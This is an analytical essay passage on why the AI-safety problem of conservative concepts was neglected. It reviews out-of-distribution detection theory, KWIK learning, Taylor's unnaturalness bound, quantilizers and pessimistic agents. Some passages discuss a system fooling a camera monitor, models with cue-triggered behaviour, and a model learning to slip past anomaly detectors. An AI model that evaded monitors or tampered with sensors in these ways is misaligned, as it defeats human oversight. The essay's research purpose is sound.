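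Detecting unusual inputs can conflict with tolerating harmless changes. Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, a method that trains a classifier to be uncertain about unrelated pictures. It improved detection on most of their tests with new classes, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy by over 10% when familiar objects appeared in an altered form, such as with added noise. They advise researchers to decide whether they want a system to handle unusual inputs or to flag them. A conservative concept has to do both, because it should allow a new shade of paint but exclude a new ingredient that happens to be toxic.

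### What theory allows

Mathematical results explain why no detector can do this without further assumptions. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extend a conference paper they published in 2022. In their set-up, a learner sees n familiar examples, S, and produces a rule A(S). It then faces a mixture D of familiar and foreign inputs. R_D is a rule's average error on that mixture, and H is the set of rules the learner may choose from. OOD detection is learnable if

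$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in H} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n)\to 0,$$

for every mixture D that could arise. In words, with enough familiar examples the learner should get close to the best available rule, whatever the foreign inputs turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the possible mixtures include every combination of familiar and foreign data, because the two can overlap. Under some conditions it is impossible even when they never overlap. Yudkowsky's number puzzle helps show why. After seeing 3, 5, 13 and 19, a learner could be in a world where 7 is familiar or one where it is foreign. Both worlds fit the examples, so any answer about 7 is wrong in one of them.

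Detection is still learnable in some cases, such as when familiar and foreign images differ clearly in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They think detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data have convenient properties, and they look for properties that make success provable. They also relax the standard by letting the number of examples a learner needs depend on the particular case. Under this standard, it is enough to know that familiar and foreign inputs always lie more than some fixed distance τ apart. It is still not enough to know only that the inputs never overlap, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

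Their learner considers every world that could have produced its examples, and accepts an input only if it is foreign in none of them:

$$B(S) = \bigcap_{D \text{ consistent with } S} \left(\text{inputs that are not foreign in } D\right)$$

This is nearly the agenda's proposal to accept only unambiguously positive instances. It also deals with the search problem. If the true world is among those the learner considers, B(S) contains no foreign input, so even a search over a billion bad candidates would find none in B(S).

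The difficulty is that the theory assumes a known gap, τ, between good and bad objects, which lets the learner safely accept everything within τ of an example. If τ is one centimetre and only length matters, a learner trained on screwdrivers between 10 and 30 centimetres long will reject the two-millimetre one. But a lethal burrito may differ from a good one by a trace of toxin, so τ would have to be minuscule, and the learner would accept little besides near-copies of the training burritos. If screwdrivers were described by detailed 3D scans instead of length, 10,000 examples would not come close to covering all the ordinary ones. The theory therefore shows that a safe and useful concept is possible if someone can say in advance how far bad objects are from good ones, which is much of what the agenda hoped a system could work out for itself.

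### Looking at the reasons behind an output

Mechanistic anomaly detection is probably the branch of the field closest to the original aim. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, proposed it in 2022. The method examines the computation inside the model to judge whether the model produced its answer for unusual reasons, whereas an ordinary detector checks whether the input looks unusual.

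In the center's main example, an AI system guards a diamond, and people check a camera. Normally the system predicts that the camera will show a diamond because the diamond is there. If it planned to put a picture in front of the lens, it would predict the same image for a different reason. The agenda's system with the printed photograph of a sandwich is in the same position. A detector that could tell these two reasons apart would draw a boundary around causes, as Yudkowsky wanted, and might catch a plan before the system carries it out.

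The experimental results are mixed. "Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for 'Quirky' Language Models", a 2025 paper by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, describes tests on models that had learned to behave differently depending on a cue in the prompt, such as the name of the person asking. They tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules for detecting the change. Some detectors separated the two kinds of behaviour very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers thought the methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use would need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

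Balachandran's study suggests the same thing, although he did not present it as a test of this idea. His detector switches off different sets of attention heads, which are components of a language or vision model, and records how the model's internal representation shifts each time. The resulting 77 numbers give much more information than a single confidence score, but the detector was still not meaningfully better than measuring plain distance in the original features.

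Neither study involved a system searching for a plan that the detector would accept. A model under pressure to pass such a check might also learn to reach bad outputs through steps that look normal, and the detector would then have the same problem as a detector that judges pictures.

### Partly absorbed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection took over the part of the problem that involves recognising unfamiliar inputs, and gave it precise definitions, a baseline and scores that researchers could compete to improve. In 2017, a student interested in classifiers that detect when an input is unlike their training examples could join this growing field, and had very little reason to call the work "conservative concepts". This explanation is an inference, since no researcher is known to have given it as a reason for not working on the agenda's version.

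The rest of the problem mostly saw little progress. Taylor and colleagues wrote only that anomaly detection could perhaps ease some of their concerns, and they listed conservative concepts separately from ambiguity identification even though they knew the two were connected. A researcher who wanted a system to make a new burrito under strong optimization pressure would have found useful tools in OOD detection, but no standard test that required a system to do this.

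## Explanation five: the problem resisted precise statement

Researchers may also have left conservative concepts alone because nobody could say exactly what the problem was. Taylor and colleagues admitted that it was "not yet entirely clear" what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or even whether these concepts are a natural kind. A natural kind is a group whose members belong together because of how the world works, and not only because people find the grouping convenient. Gold is a standard example, while the set of things that weigh less than a kilogram is not one.

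If conservative concepts are a natural kind, one general rule should pick out the sensible version of "screwdriver", "burrito" and "smile". But there may be no such rule, because a good boundary for burritos may depend on facts about food and poison that are useless for screwdrivers. The agenda's only test was that a conservative concept should match people's intuitions about conservatism. Researchers can't prove a theorem about a match with intuition, or use it to tell when the work is finished.

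At least three definitions of a conservative concept are plausible. It could be the rule that best balances being simple with covering few cases, the set of clear cases, or whatever stays close to what occurs naturally.

### Simple and small

Yudkowsky didn't specify how to weigh simplicity against smallness, but Bayesian statistics has a rule for doing so. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum used it in his PhD thesis to explain how people learn a concept from positive examples alone, as children do when their parents point at dogs but never at "non-dogs". *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) summarizes the thesis.

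The rule, known as the size principle, assumes that the examples are random draws from the concept. If a concept h has |h| members, each draw has a probability of 1/|h|, so the probability of n examples X is

$$p(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

as long as h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. In Murphy's example, someone has a rule in mind for numbers up to 100 and reveals that 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit it. Most people guess "powers of two", although "even numbers" fits too. There are six powers of two in that range and 50 even numbers, so the examples are almost 5,000 times more probable under "powers of two". If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all four examples happened to be powers of two.

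Yudkowsky's number puzzle, whose positive examples are 3, 5, 13 and 19, works the same way. The table limits the numbers to 100 and also gives each probability in bits, the number of times you would halve 1 to reach it.

| Rule | Numbers it admits | Probability of the four examples | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 22.6 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 1 in 6,561 | 12.7 |
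| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | 11.2 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 1 in 256 | 8.0 |

Fewer bits mean a better fit, so the data alone favour the exact list, which admits nothing new. Murphy meets the same problem with the powers of two. The rule "powers of two except 32" fits better than "powers of two" because 32 was not among the examples. To reject it, the learner needs a prior, a probability assigned to each rule before seeing any examples, that gives this "conceptually unnatural" rule a low probability.

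A prior works like a price for describing a rule. The learner adds the price to the cost of the data and picks the rule with the lowest total:

$$\text{total cost} = (\text{bits to describe } h) + n \log_2 |h|$$

Which rule wins depends entirely on how many bits each takes to describe. In the first of three hypothetical cases, all four rules take the same number of bits. In the second, a range such as "from 3 to 19" takes 12.3 bits, enough to single out one of the 5,050 ranges in Tenenbaum's model, and a list takes 21.9 bits, enough to single out any four numbers up to 100. In the third, the list still takes 21.9 bits but a range takes only 5. "Odd" and "prime" have equally short descriptions in all three cases.

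| Rule | Equal prices | Range costs 12.3 bits | Range costs 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 22.6 | **22.6** | 22.6 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 12.7 | 25.0 | 17.7 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 11.2 | 23.5 | **16.2** |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | **8.0** | 29.9 | 29.9 |

With equal weights, the learner picks the useless exact list. When ranges have a high weight, it picks all odd numbers, which is like allowing tiny screwdrivers. It picks a sensible conservative concept only when ranges have a low weight. Even the remaining rule, "odd numbers from 3 to 19", would win in the last column if "prime" took over 1.5 bits more to describe than "odd". The formula is exact, but someone still has to decide how conservative the learner should be by setting the weights.

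Which new cases count as ordinary also depends on the subject. Murphy gives the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. If they come from some arithmetical rule, 400 probably fits and 1183 probably doesn't, but the reverse is probably true if they are healthy cholesterol levels. A learner therefore can't identify the ordinary cases from the examples alone, which supports the doubt about a natural kind.

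It is unclear even whether new examples should widen or narrow the concept. Murphy describes a "very conservative" learner that always takes the smallest rule available. It starts with a narrow concept and widens it as examples arrive, while the full Bayesian learner starts with a broad concept and narrows it. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, Taylor reports a colleague's point that people who show a system more burritos usually mean to allow more variety. This fits the first learner better, but that learner has no prior that would count against rules like "powers of two except 32".

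Taylor considered a version of the size principle that would search for a simple set of good burritos and assume that the training burritos are uniform random samples from that set. She rejected it because she thought this assumption was too strong. Real training burritos might all come from the same few kitchens, which would make their similarity an accident of where people bought them.

Dropping the assumption causes a different problem. If someone picks objects without regard to the concept and then labels them, a rule that covers few objects has no advantage over one that covers many. Murphy works this out for the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 with three candidate rules: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers up to 100. The rules get equal weight, so the learner gives 88 a two-thirds chance of belonging and 87 a one-third chance. Seeing more powers of two would not change these probabilities.

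Taylor also objected that uniform sampling favours burritos of low complexity. Comparatively few arrangements of atoms make a very orderly burrito, so a set can include all of them without becoming much larger. More generally, the size principle penalizes a rule according to how many strange objects it admits, but a search has to find only one of them.

For example, suppose a rule admits a trillion ordinary burritos and a million strange ones. Excluding the strange ones would save about 0.0000014 bits per example, or 0.014 bits over 10,000 examples. If describing the exclusion takes even one extra bit, the learner will leave the strange burritos in.

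Taylor also tried replacing uniform sampling with the universal prior, which gives more probability to objects that a short computer program can produce. She thought this would solve the problem with orderly burritos, but it kept the strong sampling assumption and was unlikely to give reasonable results.

### Unambiguously positive

The agenda suggests accepting only unambiguously positive instances, which avoids having to weigh one kind of error against another. A "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learner would accept an instance only if every hypothesis that still fits the data classed it as positive. In the number puzzle, it would accept 7, 11 and 17 if it considered only the first three rules. If it also considered the rule that only the listed numbers qualify, it would accept no new numbers.

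A KWIK learner can recover from this by asking questions. If it asks about 7 and the answer is "yes", that rules out the exact list. If it then asks about 9 and the answer is "no", that rules out both rules about odd numbers, and only the primes remain. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) shows that with n hypotheses, where n is finite, and reliable answers, this method needs at most n − 1 questions.

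Their definition fits the conservative concepts problem well. It lets an adversary choose the inputs, so the guarantee doesn't depend on new objects resembling the training data. The learner can answer "I don't know" a limited number of times, but a single wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a limit set in advance. A system that searches for objects its own concept wrongly accepts is a kind of adversary, so this guarantee is much closer to what the agenda needed than an average error rate is.

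A well-chosen set of hypotheses can greatly reduce the number of observations the method needs. In one of Li, Littman and Walsh's examples, a bar owner knows that one regular starts fights and another prevents them, but not who they are. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups of guests, and an owner who only memorized what happened might have to see them all. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so 89 observations are enough.

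Correct answers are guaranteed only if the true rule is among the hypotheses, an assumption called realizability. Suppose the person with the number puzzle means "prime numbers from 3 to 19, except 11". A learner with only the first three rules will accept 11 without asking, because all three rules accept it. Similarly, a burrito learner, none of whose hypotheses involve toxins, could accept a poisoned burrito without asking.

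Including many more hypotheses, an obvious remedy, can stop the learner from generalizing. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, a forum post, considers a learner that has a base rule and many variants of it, each with one exception. If the base rule is right, no question can eliminate more than one wrong variant. For any new object, a KWIK learner may still have a variant that accepts everything the base rule does except that object, so it has to ask about every object separately. Its unambiguous concept never grows beyond the objects people have already labelled, so it is again the exact list.

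The post points out that this could happen if the hypotheses are computer programs, which is about as general as a set of hypotheses can be. The post suggests that the learner might favour the base rule because it has a shorter description, but doesn't claim that this works. Favouring shorter descriptions would also bring back the question of how to measure the length of a description.

Li, Littman and Walsh found that some fairly simple concepts are also difficult, including conjunctions, which accept an object only if it meets every condition on a list. "Safe to eat" might be a conjunction: no botulinum, no ricin, no radioactive iodine and so on. With n yes-or-no features, the number of questions a KWIK learner may need grows like 2 to the power of n/2, which is roughly a million for 40 features.

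A learner that is allowed to make mistakes does far better here. It can guess "no" whenever it is uncertain, and it will learn the rule after at most n + 1 mistakes, or 41 with 40 features. These mistakes are all rejections of good objects, so the system would throw away at most 41 good burritos and never accept a poisoned one. Someone must tell it which rejected burritos were good, and the features must include everything that matters. Still, this result suggests that KWIK learning is stricter than a conservative concept has to be, since it treats rejecting a good burrito as just as serious as accepting a poisoned one.

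Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, dropped the realizability assumption and let the best available hypothesis be somewhat wrong. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels people must supply may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when every hypothesis is linear. If it doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would require over a billion labels.

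Taylor and colleagues considered these limits serious. Efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and what guarantees were possible for something like a neural network was an open question. They also suggested replacing separate hypotheses with one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible questions. This approach might need only a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture includes a good distribution. But reasoning with the full distribution would be intractable, so the approach would need good approximations.

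### Close to what occurs naturally

Taylor's own proposal, which predates the agenda, uses a probability distribution instead of a boundary. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, she imagines a system with unlimited computing power, a factory that can arrange individual atoms, and files describing every atom in some training burritos. From the files, the system learns b, a probability distribution over natural burritos. If the factory could print anything, the system could pick a burrito at random from b and print it, and the result should be about as safe as a burrito made in the usual way.

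In practice, the factory can print only some burritos, the feasible set F. The system could still use b by setting the probability of everything outside F to zero and scaling up the rest to sum to 1. Taylor saw that this would be dangerous if the only printable burritos contained microscopic hostile AI systems. These burritos might be extremely rare under b, but after scaling their combined probability would be 1, so the factory would be certain to make one.

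She therefore measured how much the scaling inflates the probability of any single burrito. If f is the distribution that the system actually uses, its bits of unnaturalness are

$$u = \max_x \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}$$

This limits how dangerous f can be. By definition, f(x) is never more than 2^u times b(x). Let c(x) be the harm that burrito x does, which is zero or more. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_f[c] = \sum_x f(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \sum_x 2^u\, b(x)\,c(x) = 2^u\,\mathbb{E}_b[c]$$

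In words, the expected harm under f is at most 2^u times the expected harm of a natural burrito.

Suppose a random natural burrito has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being printable. Scaling then multiplies the probability of every printable burrito by 1,024, so u is 10. If one natural burrito in a billion is deadly, the chance that the system makes a deadly one is at most about one in a million. If one in 1,000 is deadly, the limit exceeds 100% and is useless.

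The result is attractive because it holds for every kind of harm at once, so nobody has to anticipate specific poisons such as botulinum or ricin. It also limits optimization pressure directly, because the system can make any particular burrito at most 2^u times as likely as it was under b, however highly it rates that burrito.

Taylor explained in a comment why accepting any burrito that is probable enough under b fails to turn this back into an ordinary concept. Individual burritos with a high probability tend to be small, cold and crystalline, because a warm one has so many possible arrangements of atoms that each is very improbable. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads, but it isn't typical. Arbital listed typicality as a separate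 open problem related to conservatism.

One problem Taylor pointed out with her proposal is that harmless differences also count as unnatural, so the system might be paralysed. Suppose burritos vary in 20 independent features, such as the type of bean, and a new kitchen always makes the same choice on each feature, one found in half of all natural burritos. Every burrito from this kitchen might be delicious, but the kitchen's distribution has 20 bits of unnaturalness, so the bound on harm is over a million times the natural level. A system with a limit of ten bits could not copy the kitchen. Taylor saw no clear solution, because a solution would need some way to decide which differences are safe.

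In the comments, Taylor thought it might be more promising to measure the complexity of the change needed to turn b into f. Switching to a different bean would be a small change, while adding a hostile AI system would presumably be a large one. The limit on complexity would have to be lower than the complexity of the simplest dangerous change, which nobody knows.

Another problem is the butterfly effect, since a single burrito might change the course of history for better or worse. Suppose that half of all burritos eventually do one unit of good and the other half do one unit of harm. A natural burrito then makes no difference on average. A system that picks only from the harmful half has just one bit of unnaturalness and stays within the bound, because the expected harm only doubles, from 0.5 to 1, but the good that balanced the harm is gone. A commenter made the general point that limiting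 losses in this way does not limit how much worse the system's results can be overall.

If the system uses the same f for every burrito, the bits add up, so a batch of 100 at one bit each can have 100 bits. The harm from each burrito alone stays within the original bound, but harm that depends on the whole batch may not. In Taylor's example, people could work out f from enough burritos, and f might contain a dangerous message. She suggested also limiting how unnatural the process that produces f can be, which would require a natural distribution over distributions.

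### The radioactive burrito

All of this assumes that b is given. Armstrong (2017) described in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples* how a biased b could make dangerous burritos look more natural than ordinary ones. Suppose a gamma-ray burst has raised the amount of carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, in all food on Earth. Every training burrito contains the extra carbon-14, and the system learns that this is a feature of burritos. By the time the system makes its own burritos, the radiation has faded. Nothing it can make matches b, so any burrito it makes has infinite unnaturalness.

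The designers respond by giving the system more options. Some training burritos had bits of tin foil in them, so b allows some metal. The system can now fill a burrito with nanomachines that remove some of the ordinary carbon-12, which brings the share of carbon-14 back up to the level it has learned. The nanomachines therefore lower the burrito's measured unnaturalness.

Taylor replied that these burritos should still count as very unnatural, since natural ones don't contain nanomachines. Armstrong agreed that they were pretty unnatural, but said that b did not rule them out, while it did rule out every normal burrito. He added that perhaps he should have chosen a better example. The exchange consists of just these two comments.

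Taylor's reply is right about the practical danger in this case, because a system that refused to go above ten bits would reject the nanomachines along with the normal burritos and make nothing. But Armstrong had found that when a system samples from b restricted to F, adding any options to F can only reduce the system's measured unnaturalness.

Suppose again that natural burritos have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being printable, and that the factory then learns to print a dangerous type that also has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under b. Unnaturalness falls from ten bits to nine, although half of the system's burritos are now dangerous. Taylor's bound still holds, because 512 times 1/1,024 is one half, but b assigns dangerous burritos far too high a probability. The guarantee depends on how accurately the system models what is natural, and biased examples will bias that model.

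A commenter on Taylor's post had also said that the main difficulty was in b. Acceptable burritos are a "really narrow and twisty target" among all possible arrangements of atoms. Most arrangements that are closer to one training burrito than to any other would be toxic, so a simple distance measure is a poor guide to safety. The commenter thought other representations of burritos might work better, but finding the right one is largely the original problem.

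### How the bound moved to mild optimization

The same bound underlies quantilizers, Taylor's alternative to agents that always take the best action. Her paper on them, which MIRI announced in November 2015, described an agent that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether this causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by how well they would achieve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions people normally take.

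Being in the top fraction plays the same part here as being printable does for burritos. The quantilizer gives each action in the top fraction 1/q times its original probability and all other actions a probability of zero, so its bits of unnaturalness are

$$u = \log_2 \frac{1}{q}$$

With q = 10%, u is about 3.3 bits and the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution. With q = 1%, it is at most 100 times.

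Taylor drew on the burrito post when she worked out this guarantee, and one commenter there called her proposal "the quantilizer idea". But the agenda discusses quantilizers under mild optimization, and its section on conservative concepts doesn't mention bits of unnaturalness. Taylor and colleagues argued that quantilizing is the best way to balance reward against cost if the hidden costs are as inconvenient as possible but don't make the average action very costly. They thought the main problem with quantilizers was that an appropriate distribution over actions is hard to define, which is the problem of b again.

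Taylor's bound was probably the most exact result on conservative concepts, but it was classified as work on mild optimization. Researchers who wanted to develop it had good reason to study quantilizers, and their later work was classified the same way. This may explain part of the apparent neglect. Quantilizers don't address the whole problem, however, because they limit what a system does without giving it a concept of, for example, a burrito.

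### Whether the difficulty put people off

The three definitions become exact once someone specifies the penalties for rules, the set of hypotheses, or the natural distribution, respectively. But those choices largely determine which new cases count as ordinary, which is what a conservative concept was supposed to capture. This is the best argument that the problem was hard to state precisely, though it is less clear that the difficulty kept anyone from working on it.

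Taylor's 2017 account of why she left the agenda is the closest thing to testimony for this explanation. The vague intuitions she described fit conservative concepts well, but she didn't name the problem, and no other researcher is known to have given its vagueness as a reason for avoiding it.

Several people instead saw this difficulty as a reason for more research. In the discussion of *Communicating concepts in value learning*, the commenter who raised the burrito problem presented it as an important reason for new work on concept learning. *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* likewise concludes that the trouble with exceptions calls for more research. Taylor and colleagues hoped to clarify the definition through experiments, so they didn't think a precise definition had to come first.

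Arbital listed conservatism first among the problems that might be ready for technical research. It suggested trying examples in existing machine-learning systems, building a toy model to look for something unexpected, or analysing an idealized agent mathematically. Taylor's post was already a mathematical analysis. Turning the number puzzle into a toy model would have taken very little work, but nobody is known to have published one.

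Other fields have grown without a satisfactory definition. Out-of-distribution detection had been popular for years when Fang and colleagues published their first proofs, in 2022, that it is impossible without further assumptions. In the meantime, researchers could compare their detection methods on agreed datasets. A vague problem with a shared benchmark can attract plenty of work, but conservative concepts didn't have one. Vagueness may have mattered mostly because it made a convincing test hard to build.

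Theorists are still looking for the right way to state problems of this kind. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) argues that learning to satisfy an unknown reward is intrinsically different from ordinary classification. One of its examples is a set of possible rewards that a system can learn to satisfy without any training samples. This is possible because a system that only has to produce something acceptable may not need to classify everything else correctly. Likewise, a system asked for a burrito needs to make only one good one and does not need to judge every possible burrito.

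*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) comes closer to Yudkowsky's worry about poisons. It extends a standard theory of learning from examples to a family of requirements, each with its own examples, measure of error and acceptable level of error. It examines how many requirements a learner has to see before it will also do well on unseen ones. For burritos, the question would be whether a system that has learned to avoid botulinum and ricin will also avoid radioactive iodine. The answer depends on how well the family represents what people want and on how its members are related, and the paper acknowledges that somebody still has to specify meaningful requirements.

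## Explanation four: conservative systems might do too little or protect too little

Even if somebody had worked out an exact definition, researchers might have doubted that a conservative concept was worth having. They could have worried that a system that makes only familiar things would give up the new ideas that make advanced AI valuable, so developers would choose a less cautious one. Or they could have worried that a strong search might find something dangerous inside even a narrow concept. Widening the concept would make the system more useful but leave more room for dangerous objects.

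### Giving up new solutions

The 2016 agenda gives some support to the doubt about competitiveness. In their introduction, Taylor and colleagues call intelligent systems' ability to solve problems in surprising ways "a feature, not a bug", although they add that it also helps systems find exploits. They also repeat Christiano's warning that if alignment techniques don't scale with intelligence, large gaps will emerge between what people can achieve safely with machine learning and what they can achieve efficiently.

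This warning was about alignment techniques in general, but it easily applies to conservative concepts. The agenda opens with a system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Any cure would have to differ from existing treatments, so a system with a narrow concept of "treatment" might never propose one. Taylor raised the same problem on a smaller scale, worrying that a system would reject harmless burritos from a new kitchen.

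Unusual plans can be the safer ones. Yudkowsky's article on Arbital considers a case where no other plan has as low an impact and as few side effects as synthesizing the burrito with a nanomachine. A system that insisted on cooking would then do more damage. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted a backstop in case another safety measure failed, and that he didn't want to cripple the AI's abilities. For example, if a loophole in an impact measure let a system plan to turn all matter within reach into pink cars, a step such as "disassemble stars" would be so unusual that the system would not carry it out automatically.

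How much being conservative limits a system's usefulness depends on the task. Someone who wants lunch loses almost nothing if the system only makes ordinary burritos, but a system that only makes familiar drugs may be useless to someone who wants a new one. The doubt about competitiveness is therefore a good reason not to build every AI system this way, but a weaker reason not to study the problem.

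### Loopholes in caution

Yudkowsky hoped that conservatism would help with edge instantiation, with unforeseen maximums, where the highest-scoring option is one that nobody imagined, and with context disasters, where a system behaves well until new options become available. A system that stays close to approved examples might avoid all three. But he wrote that if people rely on conservatism to prevent them, it becomes a critical component that must have "no loopholes". He thought the central idea might be simple enough to have none, but he wasn't sure.

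One of his remedies was to have the system flag unusual steps for the user, as in conservative planning. He noted only that this would have the standard problems with user checking. The agenda's section on oversight gives the example of a person who may be unable to tell whether a machine-written novel is plagiarized, because plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a person may also fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never stumble into such a complicated series.

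Flagging may also leave the user with a lot to check. If a plan has 10,000 steps and the system flags 1% of them, the user has 100 to examine. A more basic limit is that the system flags only what it classifies as unusual, so the user never sees a dangerous step that its definition of "unusual" misses. Flagging therefore helps most with the doubt about competitiveness, because it lets useful novelties through, but it still needs the kind of good judge that Christiano hoped to build.

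This explanation is an inference, because no researcher appears to have given either doubt as a reason for leaving the problem. Yudkowsky presented loopholes as a caveat to an idea he still supported in 2022, and Taylor said she left mainly because the agenda's problems were difficult. Most of the evidence on cautious systems dates from 2020 or later, so it can't have influenced anyone who left in 2017, but it helps show whether the doubts would have been reasonable.

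### An agent that assumes the worst

The agent that Cohen and Hutter designed is probably the most thorough theoretical test of both doubts. It starts with a large set of world-models, which are hypotheses about how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and updates their probabilities as it learns. It then takes the most probable models, one after another, until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total probability. It judges each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by the model in this group under which the policy would do worst:

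$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in M^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here M^β is the set of plausible models and V is the expected reward from following policy π if model ν is true. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it also considers less probable models.

For example, suppose an agent can follow a familiar recipe or a new one and has three world-models, A, B and C, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The new recipe is better under A and B but toxic under C.

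| | Familiar recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Reward under A (60%) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reward under B (30%) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reward under C (10%) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Average reward | 0.6 | **0.81** |
| Worst case, β = 80% (A and B) | 0.6 | **0.9** |
| Worst case, β = 95% (A, B and C) | **0.6** | 0 |

An agent that maximizes average reward chooses the new recipe. So does an agent with β = 80%, because A and B cover 90% of the probability. At β = 95%, the agent must also consider C, so it keeps to the familiar recipe.

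This pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy that people already trust. At each step, the agent picks one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero. In the example, suppose that β is 95%, the agent picks model A, and the mentor would probably try the new recipe. The mentor's reward is then 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, so the agent defers if the margin is less than 0.3.

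Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. For such an event E, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model μ. The proof imagines a variant of the true world that is identical until E happens and pays no reward ever after. The constant c_E is the initial probability of this variant divided by that of the true model. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so their relative probability stays the same. As long as the variant is among the models the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The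 agent must then do something else or defer.

This achieves much of what Yudkowsky wanted from a conservative concept, since nobody has to describe the disaster or even know about it. The agent could avoid poisoning people with ricin without ever having seen a ricin burrito, as long as the mentor doesn't make one. But like "Knows What It Knows" learning, the result assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world-model.

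But the theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. Curing Parkinson's disease would be unprecedented too, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid new disasters might leave the decisive step to its mentor. Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to outperform a human mentor anyway. They argue informally that people very often fail to use patterns in their environment that are 99% likely to be real, and that a 99% pessimistic agent should use them. They also prove that the agent can outperform a mentor in a simple case. The mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. The agent learns to choose heads more than half of the time, so it does better than the mentor without doing anything new.

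But 99% pessimism may be far too little for the safety result to guarantee anything. Suppose w(μ) is one half, perhaps because the agent has first watched its mentor for a long time, and c_E is one in 1,000. At β = 99%, the formula then gives an upper limit of 20 on a probability, which can never exceed 1 anyway. Keeping the limit below 1% would require a β of more than 99.9995%. The agent might be much safer than the formula guarantees, but Cohen and Hutter's case for its usefulness and their proof of its safety may apply to quite different levels of pessimism.

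The agent also needs so much computing power that nobody could run it except with a very simple set of world-models. The performance results hold only in the limit, so a developer can't use them to predict how long the agent will take to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also mention a 2003 experiment by Gaskett, who found that an earlier and more extreme form of worst-case planning did more harm than good. Their own work is evidence against both doubts, because it shows that a cautious agent can in principle match a trusted person while avoiding unknown disasters, but it shows this only for an agent that nobody can build.

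### When caution improves results

Pessimism has made systems perform better in offline reinforcement learning, a practical area of machine learning. These systems learn from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without trying anything out. They usually learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given situation, and then favour actions with high estimates.

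The difficulty resembles the tiny screwdriver example. Estimates for actions that are missing from the record can be badly wrong, and a system that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose a familiar action is worth 5 and the system estimates it correctly, while an untried action is worth 1 but has an estimate of 9. The system will choose the untried action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would then get a reward of 1 and correct the estimate, but an offline system learns only from the record, so the error remains.

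Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

The first average is over actions the system's current policy would take in situation s, and the second is over actions in the record. Minimizing the difference lowers the estimates of actions that are more common under the policy than in the record, and raises those of recorded actions. The number α sets the strength of this penalty. If the penalty lowers the untried action's estimate from 9 to 4, the system chooses the familiar action and gets 5 instead of 1.

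Kumar and colleagues report that policies trained with conservative Q-learning often achieved two to five times the final return of earlier offline methods. It was also the only method they tested that beat simple imitation on several realistic datasets of human behaviour, and it added fewer than 20 lines of code to standard algorithms. So a developer may want a conservative system purely for its performance, contrary to the doubt that such systems can compete.

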